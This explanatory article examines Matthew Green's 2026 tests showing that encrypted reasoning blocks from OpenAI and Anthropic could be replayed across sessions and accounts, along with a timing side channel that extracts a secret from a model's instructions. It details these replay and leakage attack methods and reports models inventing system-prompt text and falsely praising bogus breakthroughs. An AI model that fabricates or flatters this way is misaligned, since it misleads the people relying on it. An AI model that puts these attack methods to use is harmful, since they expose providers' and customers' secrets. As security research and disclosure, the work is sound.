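# Matthew Green's discovery that encrypted AI reasoning blocks can be reused across sessions

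## What encrypted reasoning blocks are and why providers send them to customers

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer a question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to such models but do not let customers read the reasoning in full. They send it to the customer as an encrypted reasoning block, which is a long unreadable string. The customer's software sends the block back with its next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

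In May 2026 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, saw an error message about one of these blocks while configuring an AI agent, and spent a weekend testing them. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), he reported that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks from other conversations, and even from other customers' accounts. In August a team led from Tübingen, Germany, reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) that it had used the same property to recover hidden reasoning as readable text from all three companies' models.

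### What a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers train a reasoning model to produce many tokens of reasoning, also known as a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. In its reasoning, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks an intermediate result, and drops the approach if the check fails.

A model's reasoning takes the form of ordinary text. Ronacher (2026) illustrates this in *What Is Reasoning* with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and inspect. When GPT-OSS begins to reason, it emits a special marker that opens an "analysis" channel. Software around the model detects the marker and diverts the text that follows into a separate stream, until another marker opens the final answer. Separating reasoning from the answer therefore depends on the model emitting the markers as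 it was trained to, and on the software sorting the output. Ronacher notes that a model may leak its reasoning if someone tricks it about which channel it is writing in.

With a downloadable model, anyone can read both streams. Customers of a commercial model use an API, the interface through which their programs send requests and receive replies, and the provider chooses what to put in the reply. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which a program asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reply opens with a few lines of Euclid's algorithm and then gives the answer, 21. Those opening lines are a summary of Claude's reasoning written by a different model. No setting returns the full reasoning as readable text, but the same reply contains it in encrypted form, in a field somewhat misleadingly named "signature".

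The three providers use different names for the same arrangement.

| Provider | Where the encrypted block sits | What the customer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the "signature" field of a thinking block | a summary, which newer models leave out unless the customer asks for it |
| OpenAI | the "encrypted_content" property of a reasoning item | a summary, on request |
| Google's *Gemini thinking* | the "signature" field of a thought step | a summary, on request |

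All three providers charge for all the reasoning tokens, including those the customer never sees, so they report how many were used. OpenAI says the number usually ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

When the conversation continues, the model receives its original reasoning rather than the summary. Anthropic explains that its server rebuilds this reasoning by decrypting the signature, whose contents the customer cannot inspect. If the provider left the summary field empty and a customer writes something there before sending the block back, the server ignores it.

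### Why providers hide the reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it hid the model's reasoning from users. OpenAI might one day want to search the reasoning for signs that the model is manipulating the user. That only works if the reasoning is candid, and training the model to keep it polite or within policy would make it less so. OpenAI therefore chose not to train the reasoning in this way. Reasoning without such training may contain things a company would not want users to see, so OpenAI hid it and showed a summary instead. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

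On the same day, the software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), interpreted the second of those phrases as a wish to stop other companies from training their models on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. He disliked the policy because developers who can't see how the model handled a complicated prompt find it much harder to work out what went wrong, and they also pay for the hidden reasoning.

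Training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another is called distillation. Reasoning is more useful for this than answers because it gives the copying model every intermediate step to imitate. Panfilov and colleagues add that reasoning can expose something of how the developer trained the original model. By 2026 distillation had become the providers' leading explanation for encrypting reasoning. Anthropic's customer article *Preserved thinking* says the company does so to prevent unauthorised distillation, which it describes as an industrial business that can involve thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic also worries that a copied system can inherit a model's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI likewise presents some of its current rules for reasoning blocks as a safeguard against distillation.

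These are the companies' own accounts, and the safety argument supports a practice that also serves their commercial interests. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters. The concern about unsafe text has some independent support, since Panfilov and colleagues found hazardous information in the reasoning behind answers that properly refused a harmful request. Anthropic's API also has a separate type of block, with no readable text, for reasoning that the company has redacted on safety grounds.

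Providers also guard against customers getting the hidden reasoning by asking the model to repeat it. On several recent Claude models, a request that tries to draw the reasoning into the visible answer may end in a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction". A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model past its training or safeguards so that it does what the provider meant it to refuse. Because a model has to receive its reasoning in decrypted form to use it, a jailbreak might get the model to reveal that reasoning without breaking the encryption.

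### Why the block goes to the customer

The way these services store conversations, or avoid storing them, explains why a provider would send customers text it wants to keep secret.

A model retains nothing between requests, so it has to read the whole conversation again each time. Either the provider or the customer must therefore keep a copy. In a stateful API, which Google and OpenAI both offer, the provider keeps it, and the customer's program sends only the new message and a reference to the stored conversation. In a stateless API, the provider keeps no record between requests, so the customer's program resends the entire conversation each time.

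The reasoning has to be part of what the program resends, above all when the model uses tools. A tool is a function that the customer's program runs on the model's behalf, such as a database search or a booking. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* works through a case in which a user asks for the status of flight AA100 and wants a taxi two hours before departure if the flight is late. In outline, the exchange runs like this:

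1. The customer's program sends the user's sentence along with descriptions of two tools, one for checking flights and one for booking taxis. The model reasons about the task and calls the flight tool. The provider returns that call with an encrypted block attached, which we can call block A.
2. The customer's program runs the flight check and learns that the plane is delayed, with departure at 12 PM. It then sends a second request containing the user's sentence, the tool call, block A and the result of the check. With its earlier reasoning restored from block A, the model calls the taxi tool for 10 AM. Block B comes back with this call.
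3. The program books the taxi and sends a third request. This holds everything so far, including blocks A and B, plus the confirmation of the booking. The model can now write its reply to the user.
4. Suppose the user then asks for a larger car. That opens a new turn, and the program sends the history once more with the new question at the end.

Google Cloud compares the block to a "save state", as in a video game. The model pauses in the middle of a task while another program runs the tool it called, and the block lets it resume with its reasons for the call intact. Providers differ in how strictly they require customers to return the block. Google's Gemini 3 models return an error if a required block is missing from the current turn. Anthropic requires customers to return the blocks during tool use and recommends it otherwise.

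Some customers cannot use the stateful alternative. OpenAI offers eligible businesses what it calls zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that under this arrangement the company does not retain their prompts or the model's responses once it has processed a request. A provider that has made this promise cannot store unfinished reasoning while the customer's program checks a flight, and it does not want to hand over the reasoning in readable form. Encryption solves both problems because the customer stores the text and the provider needs to keep only the key. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a tutorial from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models, recommends encrypted reasoning specifically to customers who cannot use the API statefully. OpenAI now includes the encrypted block by default whenever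 a customer has zero data retention or has switched storage off.

Panfilov and colleagues point out that the design also saves the provider the cost of storing reasoning for every open conversation.

### Tampering and replay

Once the block is in the customer's hands, the provider has to worry about more than the customer reading it. A customer who could alter the reasoning could put words in the model's mouth and steer what it does next. The standard protection against both dangers is authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also makes any alteration of it detectable. McGrew (2008), in *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption*, set out a common form of it for internet protocols. A later specification by McGrew restates the four inputs to encryption:

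- a secret key $K$, which in this case only the provider holds;
- the plaintext $P$, here the model's reasoning;
- a nonce $N$, a value that the provider changes for every message so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results;
- associated data $A$, which is information that the encryption does not hide but that must match when someone decrypts the message.

The algorithm uses these inputs to compute a ciphertext, $C = \mathrm{Enc}(K, N, A, P)$, which includes a short check value called a tag. Decryption takes $K$, $N$, $A$ and $C$, recomputes the tag, and returns $P$ if the two tags match or an error otherwise.

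Suppose a customer called Ann is running the taxi task in session 1, and the model has reasoned that the flight is late and the taxi should come at 10. The provider encrypts that sentence and sends Ann the block. It could leave the associated data empty or put Ann's account and session 1 there. This choice doesn't change Ann's ordinary use of the service, but it greatly affects where else the block will work.

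| What the provider receives | Associated data empty | Associated data names Ann and session 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's block, unaltered, in session 1 | passes | passes |
| Ann's block with one character changed | error | error |
| Ann's block, unaltered, in her session 2 | passes | error |
| Ann's block, unaltered, from Ben's account | passes | error |

The second row of the table is tampering, which authenticated encryption catches in either column. The last two rows are replay, in which someone sends an unaltered block outside the place in the conversation where the provider made it. With empty associated data, replay succeeds even though the encryption is working correctly. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* corrects McGrew's text to say that decryption will almost certainly fail when an adversary who does not know the key crafts the nonce, ciphertext and associated data. That guarantee does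 not cover Ben's replay because, although he does not know the key, he is sending an exact copy of a block the provider made.

The right-hand column works because the server fills in the associated data itself, using the account and session of the request it is handling, instead of trusting the sender to supply it. When Ben's request arrives, the server tries to decrypt the block with "Ben, session 9", but the provider encrypted it with "Ann, session 1", so the tag does not match and decryption fails. Using associated data to make a block valid only for the user, session or model it came from is called context binding, and it is a textbook technique. Google's *I want to bind ciphertext to its context*, in the documentation for its cryptography library Tink, recommends it for almost the same situation, in which a service leaves encrypted data with its clients and needs to detect when client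 A presents client B's data.

The nonce is different for every message, but it doesn't prevent replay because it travels with the ciphertext and is copied along with the block. A server could in principle refuse any nonce it had seen before, but a stateless service keeps no record of them, and the rule would also reject legitimate requests. In the taxi exchange, the customer's program sent block A in the second request, again in the third, and again when the user wanted a larger car. Since programs routinely resend blocks, only the context in which a block arrives distinguishes a legitimate resend from a replay.

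Providers can choose how much context to bind a block to, but strict binding could prevent a customer from switching to a cheaper model halfway through a task and keeping the reasoning. Google tells customers who switch models to go on sending the earlier model's blocks. In the taxi exchange, block A only has to work later in Ann's own conversation. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that storing blocks with customers requires the blocks to be portable across conversations, users and models. That seems too strong, since they also acknowledge that providers could have restricted decryption to the same conversation and model. It is much harder to think of a use for portability between unrelated accounts than for portability between models.

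As of July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, none of the providers had published a detailed description of its encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic have since documented some of the conditions under which they reject or drop a block, but in the spring of 2026 outsiders had to infer the design from how the service behaved. Green observed that the strings grew when the model reasoned for longer and that changing any of the encrypted data produced an error, which suggested authenticated encryption. When he sent back an old block unaltered, he got no error, which suggested that blocks were not bound to their context.

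If a server accepts Ann's block from Ben's account, it does not require the block to match the account. Both Green and the Tübingen team concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers, which is the simplest explanation. But Panfilov and colleagues also report that a block's header can include a key identifier, and a server that used it to look up the right key would accept Ann's block even if every customer had a separate key. Acceptance also doesn't show that the model reads the decrypted text, since the server could decrypt the block without returning an error and then discard it.

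## Green's replay tests and the providers' first replies

Green came across encrypted reasoning by accident. In a later post on another subject, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, Green (2026) lists wireless networks, payment systems and digital content protection among the fields he has worked in. In both digital content protection and encrypted reasoning, a company gives its customers encrypted material that they have to store but can't open themselves.

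In May 2026, Green was setting up OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks for its user. While connecting it to Claude, he got an error about the signature in a "thinking" block and wondered why anyone would sign a model's thoughts. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, he reasoned that if the provider was checking for tampering, tampering must have security implications.

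Green spent about twenty hours of a weekend on the question and used about 5 million tokens of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran many of the experiments. At one point Codex would not continue until he had uploaded pictures of his driver's licence to an OpenAI page for vetting people who do security work.

### The structure of the blocks

The blocks arrive in Base64, which writes bytes as ordinary letters and digits. Anyone can convert a block back into bytes and look at its layout, but this doesn't decrypt it. The core of each block looked random to Green, and he took it for authenticated encryption on the evidence already described. The core also gets longer as the reasoning does, which suggests that it contains the reasoning itself, because a reference number for text stored at the provider would stay the same length.

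Green drew a diagram of OpenAI's blocks, which he labelled partly a guess, on the assumption that they follow Fernet, a public format for encrypted tokens. A Fernet token consists of a byte of value 128, eight bytes that give its creation time, a random starting value, the ciphertext and a tag, in that order. Some months earlier, a developer had posted an OpenAI block in a forum thread, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*. Its first byte is 128, and the next eight, read as a time, give 10:41 UTC on November 14, 2025. The identifier of the message that came with the block contains the same time, to the second. This is good evidence that OpenAI's blocks open the way Fernet tokens do, but the rest of the layout is still a guess.

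Fernet has no input for associated data. If OpenAI uses it unmodified and wants to tie a block to an account, it has to include the account's identifier in the encrypted text and compare it with the sender's after decryption.

Anthropic's layout, which Green called "wildly overcomplicated", has several opaque fields. One is 64 bytes long, the length of a common kind of digital signature. In *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs*, the first version of the post, Green (2026) wrote that the block appeared to contain no digital signature despite the name "signature", though this field made him suspicious. In the later version, he kept the conclusion but replaced the suspicion with a mention of tests he had run on the field. Anyone with the right public key can check a digital signature, but checking the tag in authenticated encryption requires the secret key. Anthropic both makes and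 checks the blocks, so it has no obvious need for a digital signature.

The opaque fields also authenticated one another, so Green got an error if he changed one or replaced it with a field from another block. He could alter everything else. A customer therefore can't build a new block from pieces of old ones and has to replay a whole one.

He also noticed that Anthropic's nonces were 12 bytes long, which suggests one of two common ciphers, and thought them "probably a bit too short". Short nonces make it more likely that two messages will share one, which can expose their contents. If a provider chooses 12-byte nonces at random and encrypts $n$ blocks under one key, the probability of at least one repeat is about $n^2/2^{97}$. For a trillion blocks, it is roughly six in a million. Cryptographers usually aim for much smaller risks, and this one grows faster when more customers share a key.

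### The replay tests

Since he could neither read the blocks nor alter them, Green tried sending unaltered ones back in the wrong place.

| What Green sent | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A block with its encrypted data altered | error | error |
| An older block, in the same session | no error | no error |
| A block from another session | no error | no error |
| A block from another account | no error | no error |
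| A block from another model | no error | difficulties |

The least surprising result is that blocks can be reused within a session, since a program using a stateless API has to resend old blocks, as the taxi example showed, and the server has to accept them. Green also asked whether the server would accept a block in the wrong order, and Panfilov and colleagues say his result covers this. If so, the providers were not checking a block's position in the conversation.

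Green also replayed the block in a different session, with a different conversation history. The server accepted it again, so the server was not comparing the block with the messages around it. Green reports this result a little more cautiously, writing that replay "also seems to work" across sessions.

To test reuse across accounts, he took blocks from a session on one OpenAI or Anthropic account and sent them in a session on another account with the same company. This test's result is the most worrying, because someone who obtained another person's block could get the provider to process it.

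The companies' results differed only when Green tested blocks across models. OpenAI's API accepted a block from one model in a request to another. "The Claudes got fussy about this," Green writes, but he doesn't say whether he got errors or the models ignored the blocks. In July, the Tübingen team found that most of the Claude models it tested could read one another's blocks.

Green doesn't say how many trials he ran for any of these tests, and GPT-5.5 is the only model he names in connection with them. The missing counts matter mainly for the tests of how a model responds to a block, because responses vary between attempts. A server's check on whether to accept a block should give the same result every time, so a few attempts are enough to learn what it does.

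### The inference to a single key

Green inferred from the results across accounts that each provider was "probably using a single global key" to encrypt and authenticate all the reasoning it sends to customers.

Acceptance alone proves less than this. Suppose again that Ben sends a block that the provider made for Ann. If the server accepts it, the server could verify the block and had no rule against accepting it from Ben. It may not even have decrypted the text. Fernet, for example, uses one half of its key to encrypt and the other half to compute a tag from the ciphertext, so a server can check the tag and then discard the block without decrypting it.

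The server's acceptance of a replayed block also doesn't show how many keys the provider has. A server could hold a separate key for each customer and look up the right one from an identifier in the block, or it could calculate each customer's key from a master secret and an account number in the block. In both cases the block determines which key the server uses, regardless of who sent it, so Ben's replay succeeds.

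| Design | Ben replays Ann's block | Someone steals one key |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all customers, no account check | no error | every customer's blocks are exposed |
| A key for each customer, chosen from the block | no error | one customer's blocks are exposed |
| One key for all, with an account number inside that the server compares | error that can name the mismatch | every customer's blocks are exposed |
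| A key for each customer, chosen from the sender's account | general decryption error | one customer's blocks are exposed |

Green's test rules out the last two designs for the requests he made, but it can't distinguish between the first two. The first is simpler to build and run, which is a fair reason to think it more likely, and his "probably" is about right. The August paper is similarly careful, stating that providers "appear to be" using one key. But Panfilov and colleagues write in their summary for the security company Snyk that after Green's report "it was confirmed" that providers "appear to" do so. Further successful replays could not have confirmed it, because they would look the same under either design.

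The number of keys matters to customers with zero data retention. The only lasting copies of their reasoning are in blocks on their own systems, but the provider still has the key that opens them. Green describes everyone's reasoning as "escrowed" under one key that does not change often. A thief or rogue employee with that key could read any customer's old blocks they managed to obtain. If each account had its own key, a stolen key would expose only one customer's blocks, and the provider could make a departing customer's old blocks permanently unreadable by deleting that customer's key.

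Zero data retention still offers some protection when a provider uses a single key, because a thief would have to collect the blocks from the customers who store them. Green also doesn't explain how he knows that the key rarely changes. A weekend of tests could show only that blocks a few days old still worked, and a provider might well change its key regularly but keep the old keys to decrypt earlier blocks.

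### Evidence that OpenAI sometimes checked the account

Before Green, the developer who posted the block from November 2025 had wondered whether one customer could use another's blocks. The developer asked whether OpenAI encrypted reasoning separately for each organization (OpenAI's term for the customer that an API key belongs to) and invited other people to send the block back from their own organizations and see what happened. A reply in another thread, *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, repeats the invitation and adds that nobody had yet taken it up.

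By February 2026 some customers had accidentally replayed reasoning blocks across organizations, and the blocks failed. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how this affected LiteLLM, software that can spread a company's requests over several accounts to avoid usage limits. When one request returned a reasoning block and the next went out under a different organization's API key, OpenAI's API rejected the block because its "organization_id did not match the target organization". The more accounts a customer used, the more often this happened. LiteLLM's developers solved the problem by labelling each block with the account it came from and sending the follow-up request there.

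Some customers also have a legitimate reason to want blocks that work across accounts. In this incident, LiteLLM's users were moving their own conversations between accounts they had set up.

In *Codex App*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user reports the same error. The user had reached a usage limit while logged in through ChatGPT, switched to a personal API key, and could no longer resume the session. *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem*, a developer's 2026 blog post, describes a similar obstacle for services that resell access to a pool of ChatGPT subscriptions. The post cites a July 9 note, in the software for building such pools, that encrypted reasoning is tied to the account it came from.

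These reports appear to conflict with Green's result for OpenAI. But his result has strong support from the summer, when the Tübingen team found blocks from other people's GPT sessions in public logs and decoded them. It seems that only some blocks could be reused across accounts in 2026.

OpenAI may have checked the organization only on certain routes. LiteLLM's worked example uses a Codex model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the other two reports also involve Codex. The company may instead have checked only blocks that contained an organization number. Or Green's two accounts may have belonged to the same organization, in which case his blocks would have passed the check. That wouldn't explain the July result, though, and his description of "a different account altogether" suggests that he thought of them as separate. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

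To report a mismatched organization, the server must have read the organization's number in the block, either from an unencrypted label or from text that it could decrypt. Kankute and colleagues took the error to mean that OpenAI encrypts each organization's blocks with that organization's own key. But if the server had simply tried the wrong key, the tag would not have matched and the server could not have told whose block it was. A reply in *Codex App* makes much the same point and suggests that the blocks have an outer layer of encryption or obfuscation common to all customers.

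A single key, with an account number inside the encrypted text, would produce exactly this error. That design would also suit Fernet, which has no other place for the number. So the rejections are compatible with Green's inference about the key, and if anything they make it slightly more plausible for OpenAI. But they mean that his result across accounts can't be extended to every request OpenAI was handling at the time.

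### Whether the model reads a replayed block

A server can accept a block and never pass its contents to the model, and some services do this by design. OpenAI's tutorial from the o3 period says that when the user begins a new turn, the API discards the reasoning from the previous one, even if the program has sent it back. The forum reply that invited people to try another organization's block warned that if the request went through, "you might not know if it was dropped".

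Panfilov and colleagues later found that the block's position mattered. All the GPT models they tested accepted a block placed in the current turn, as did the 4.5 generation of Claude. Blocks placed in a past turn worked only with models that keep earlier reasoning, such as Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series. If a tester put a block in the wrong place for a model, the request would succeed but the model would behave as if the block were absent.

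A replayed block may be accepted without being "semantically active", a phrase Green borrowed from GPT-5.5. A block is semantically active if the model takes in what it contains. To show this, a tester has to find something in the model's output that could only have come from the block.

Green ran many experiments to find such a case and published one from GPT-5.5. In the first session, the model reasoned about a social security number. Green then replayed the encrypted block in a new session on a different account, and the same number appeared in the output, although nothing in the new session had asked for it. He wondered who "Mike" was, apparently a name that had appeared with the number.

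A social security number has nine digits, so a model that hadn't read the block would have about one chance in a billion of producing the same one. Coincidence would be a serious possibility only if the number were a stock example that models have often seen. Assuming it was not, the server must have decrypted a block from one account and given the text to a model working for another, since checking the tag alone could not have produced that output. One such case is enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how often.

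In Green's tests, the models accepted most replayed blocks, but the blocks rarely had a visible effect on what the models wrote. Models differed widely in how they handled the blocks.

Green also tried to make the leak more useful to an attacker. He had a model think about a very sensitive secret in one session, then replayed the block in another session where he had done his best to make the model willing to reveal everything it knew. He found some evidence that the secret went into the encrypted block when he asked the model to think about it. But if he had also told the model to keep the secret out of its answer, it mostly still withheld the secret after the replay.

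One possible reason is that the reasoning in the block included the instruction as well as the secret, so a replay brought both into the new session. Another is that OpenAI and Anthropic train their stronger models not to disclose their reasoning. Green doesn't say which explanation he favours. The Tübingen team later got around this by giving the blocks to weaker models.

Green called the project "mostly a disappointing" one. He remained convinced that some wording would get a model to reveal what was in the blocks, but admitted he couldn't prove it and said he was publishing partly so that someone else could try. He also noted that in the case that did work, he had supplied the number himself, so he had shown only that text he could get a model to write openly might also end up in a block. He thought the finding would become more interesting if the blocks could contain the platform's secrets.

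That seems too modest. The number carried over from one account to another, and an attacker who sent a stranger's block would not have supplied its contents. But Green had no reliable way to make the model repeat those contents.

### The reports to OpenAI and Anthropic

Green reported the replays to both companies through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. He included a separate finding about what an observer can learn from the length and timing of a model's reasoning. He doesn't mention testing Google's models or sending Google a report.

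OpenAI told Green that his report could not be reproduced. He sent his scripts, "but too late", perhaps meaning that the company had already closed the case. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in either finding, though it might change its documentation to warn developers who build applications on its models. Green called this reply quite reasonable, except that it relied on those developers to protect themselves. He took the two responses as permission to publish.

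All this seems to have happened quickly. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* appeared on Friday, May 29, and Green writes that he had set up the agent "last week". If he meant that literally, he did most of the testing on May 23 and 24, and the two companies dealt with his report in about five days. By comparison, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report, according to its security bounty rules as of July 2024.

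OpenAI's reply is easy to understand if its staff were trying to reproduce the social security number case, because most of Green's own replays had no visible effect. He gives no success rate, but if one replay in twenty had produced something visible, someone who tried ten times would have had about a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing. The first report also seems to have lacked the scripts that would have made the replays easy to repeat. Bounty programmes commonly expect the researcher to show how to reproduce an issue. Under Anthropic's rules, a report without enough detail to do so is not eligible for a reward.

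It is harder to explain why OpenAI could not reproduce Green's reuse of a block across accounts, since that should not depend on luck. If Green was right, the company's staff only had to copy a block from one account to another and see whether the API returned an error. They may have used a route where the API did check the organization, and got the same rejection as LiteLLM's customers. That would explain the different results, but it is a guess, because Green doesn't quote OpenAI's message or say which of his findings the company had tested.

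The finding also did not fit neatly into OpenAI's rules. The July 2024 rules excluded anything that concerned only the content of a model's responses, unless it had a further "directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI (2026) widened the scope in March, when it opened a second bounty programme for safety problems. The new programme covers model outputs that return "proprietary information related to reasoning". That description fits the Tübingen team's later attack very well, but it fits Green's case less well because the number he recovered was his own. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and one category of prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify, namely attacks in which an attacker's text takes control of a victim's agent. Green does not say which of OpenAI's programmes he used, though the company's staff can pass reports between them.

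Anthropic had other reasons for its decision. Since Anthropic (2026) closed a separate reporting channel in early May, all vulnerability reports to the company had gone to its bounty programme, so the people who assessed Green's finding presumably had a good view of the other reports coming in. Green had not shown them any stolen data. The contents of the blocks he replayed came from his own prompts, and the one published case of a model reading a replayed block across accounts involved an OpenAI model. An attacker would also have needed to obtain a victim's block, and Green did not expect a large reward. A company could reasonably give the problem a low priority on that evidence.

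The evidence did not support the stronger conclusion that there were no security implications at all. Anthropic encrypts reasoning to keep customers from reading it. Green had shown that its API would process a customer's block for a stranger, and that another company's model had revealed a block's contents when a stranger submitted it. Strangers could also be expected to obtain blocks, because customers had no reason to treat an unreadable string as sensitive. The developer on OpenAI's forum had posted one publicly.

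The proposed warning in the documentation could help an application's developer keep outsiders from inserting blocks into a conversation. But it could not protect anyone whose block had already reached another account, since only Anthropic could make its server refuse the block. Green made a similar argument in the post. He could not say exactly what harm would follow, but he thought providers were "better off patching holes before you see the water coming through them".

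On August 11 Green added a note to the top of his post, *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, saying that a group of researchers from all over Europe had been inspired by it and had "turned it into a real working attack". His account of the replay tests and the companies' responses is unchanged from the version online two days after publication.

In their August paper, Panfilov and colleagues credit Green with reporting that "the providers" saw no security implications in replays or side channels, and they present part of this as a quotation from him. Green attributes that view only to Anthropic, and the quoted words are not his. By his account, OpenAI said it could not reproduce the finding and so did not judge its implications.

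## Green's measurements of reasoning length and response time

The other finding Green reported to OpenAI and Anthropic involves a side channel instead of replay. Security researchers use this term for a measurable by-product, such as length or response time, that reveals something about hidden data. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green asked whether how long a model reasoned could reveal a secret, even if the secret appeared in nothing the model wrote to the user.

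### The design of the test

A developer who builds an application on a model gives the model standing instructions that users don't see. A shop, for example, might include a discount code and tell the model never to reveal it. Green put a secret in such instructions, and the model didn't reveal it, even when he asked nicely. He admits that he is no expert in jailbreaks, so someone more skilled might have extracted it directly.

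He then asked the model to reason about a single bit of the secret. The model had to do a simple computation if the bit was 0, or work out a long checksum (a number computed step by step from a string of data) if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, so the model could comply without violating its instructions. But it reasoned for much longer when the bit was 1.

The difference appears in the size of the encrypted reasoning block, the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports, and the response time. OpenAI gives the token count in a field called "reasoning_tokens", and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar field for Claude. These counts precisely measure the hidden text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 paper, reports that more than 99 percent of them match the length of the reasoning recovered from GPT-5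 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The block and the token count normally go to the developer, who wrote the instructions and already knows the secret. Someone using the application through a chat window can usually measure only the response time. Green also measured response time and found a very similar signal, so he expects the secret to leak through most chat interfaces.

### Turning lengths into bits

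Green's secret was a single byte, 0xA3. The prefix "0x" marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits. A is 1010 and 3 is 0011, so the byte in binary is 10100011. Green prints the bits from right to left, starting with the least significant, as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

| Bit, in Green's order | Value of the position | Expected reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | long |
| 1 | 2 | long |
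| 0 | 4 | short |
| 0 | 8 | short |
| 0 | 16 | short |
| 1 | 32 | long |
| 0 | 64 | short |
| 1 | 128 | long |

The values of the positions that hold a 1 add up to 1 + 2 + 32 + 128 = 163, which is 0xA3. Reading Green's list as ordinary binary would give 197, or 0xC5.

Green ran ten trials for each of the eight positions, 80 in all. To convert the trials into bits, an attacker needs a threshold. If the model writes about 200 tokens of reasoning for the simple computation and about 3,000 for the checksum, for example, the attacker could set the threshold at 1,000 and read anything longer as a 1. The attacker can find a good threshold without knowing the secret by asking the model to do each computation directly and seeing how long it takes.

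Repeating each trial corrects for occasional mistakes. If one trial in ten fell on the wrong side of the threshold, an attacker who tried each bit once would get the whole byte right 43 percent of the time. Taking the majority of ten independent trials would raise that to about 99 percent. Green doesn't give his threshold or error rate or name the model, but he writes that he extracted secrets belonging to an application.

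The method is slow but practical for short secrets. A random code of twelve letters and digits contains about 62 bits, so ten trials per bit would take 620 requests, or about three and a half hours at twenty seconds each.

### The search for the providers' own instructions

Green had planted the secret himself. He hoped to use the same method on system prompts, the instructions that providers write for their own models. He planned to ask true-or-false questions about each character in turn. Seven such questions can identify one of 128 possible characters, so a 1,000-character prompt would take 70,000 requests at ten trials per question.

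Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both refused to help Green extract confidential information, even though he had passed an identity check. He switched to Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, which did not refuse. It congratulated him on each apparent breakthrough, but all of them turned out to be bogus. He concluded that the GPT-5 models and Claude have no system prompt when a customer calls them through the API, although both claimed to have one and invented plausible text when he pressed them.

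The method has a serious weakness, because a model that is making up a prompt can reason about its letters just as it would about real ones, and the response times will look equally convincing. Green could check his result for 0xA3 because he knew the answer. An attacker looking for an unknown prompt would need outside confirmation. Getting the same text twice wouldn't be enough, since a model may repeat made-up text.

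*Just Ask* (2026) reports more success with a different approach, using coding agents to question models through standard API access. It concludes that current technology can't keep prompts secret. That seems to conflict with Green's finding that there was nothing to extract, unless the models or services differed or some of the recovered prompts were made up. Green says ChatGPT and Claude's public website do have system prompts, but he didn't attack them and left the question open with a "maybe".

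### Other research on length and timing

The closest precedent is from December 2024. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, had models sort texts into two classes and explain each choice, and found that explanations for one class tended to be longer. Their attacker first sends 200 texts whose classes are known and fits a threshold

$$T = \alpha L + \beta,$$

where $L$ is the length of the input in bytes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values that best separate the two classes. The attacker then compares the length of a victim's response with $T$. With example answers in the prompt that exaggerated the difference, this worked 86.9 percent of the time on GPT-4o, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

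The success rate was 74.7 percent when Zhang and colleagues used response time over the internet instead of the exact token count. Response time is a noisier signal on a commercial service because the load on the servers keeps changing. The correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987 on the researchers' own machines but only 0.370 for GPT-4o. They partly corrected for this by sending their own requests at the same time to measure the current delay. They also foresaw something like Green's attack, suggesting that when a model explains which rules a user has broken, the length of the explanation might reveal the rules in its instructions.

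Most later studies concern an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, who watches encrypted traffic between a user and a model. Services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each piece. An early attack of this type, by Weiss and colleagues, reconstructed 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

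In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could spot one sensitive topic among many. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. On 17 of 28 models, their classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure of how well they found the target conversations without raising false alarms. The classifiers relied mostly on packet sizes. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100 percent using sizes alone and 64.3 percent using timing alone.

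Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (September 2026) tried a broader task in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, using 60,000 interactions across ten models. From the traffic alone, they identified with 76.7 percent accuracy which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, such as coding or mathematics. Guessing would give about 17 percent. The task is harder in practice because a user's request may not belong to any category the eavesdropper has prepared for.

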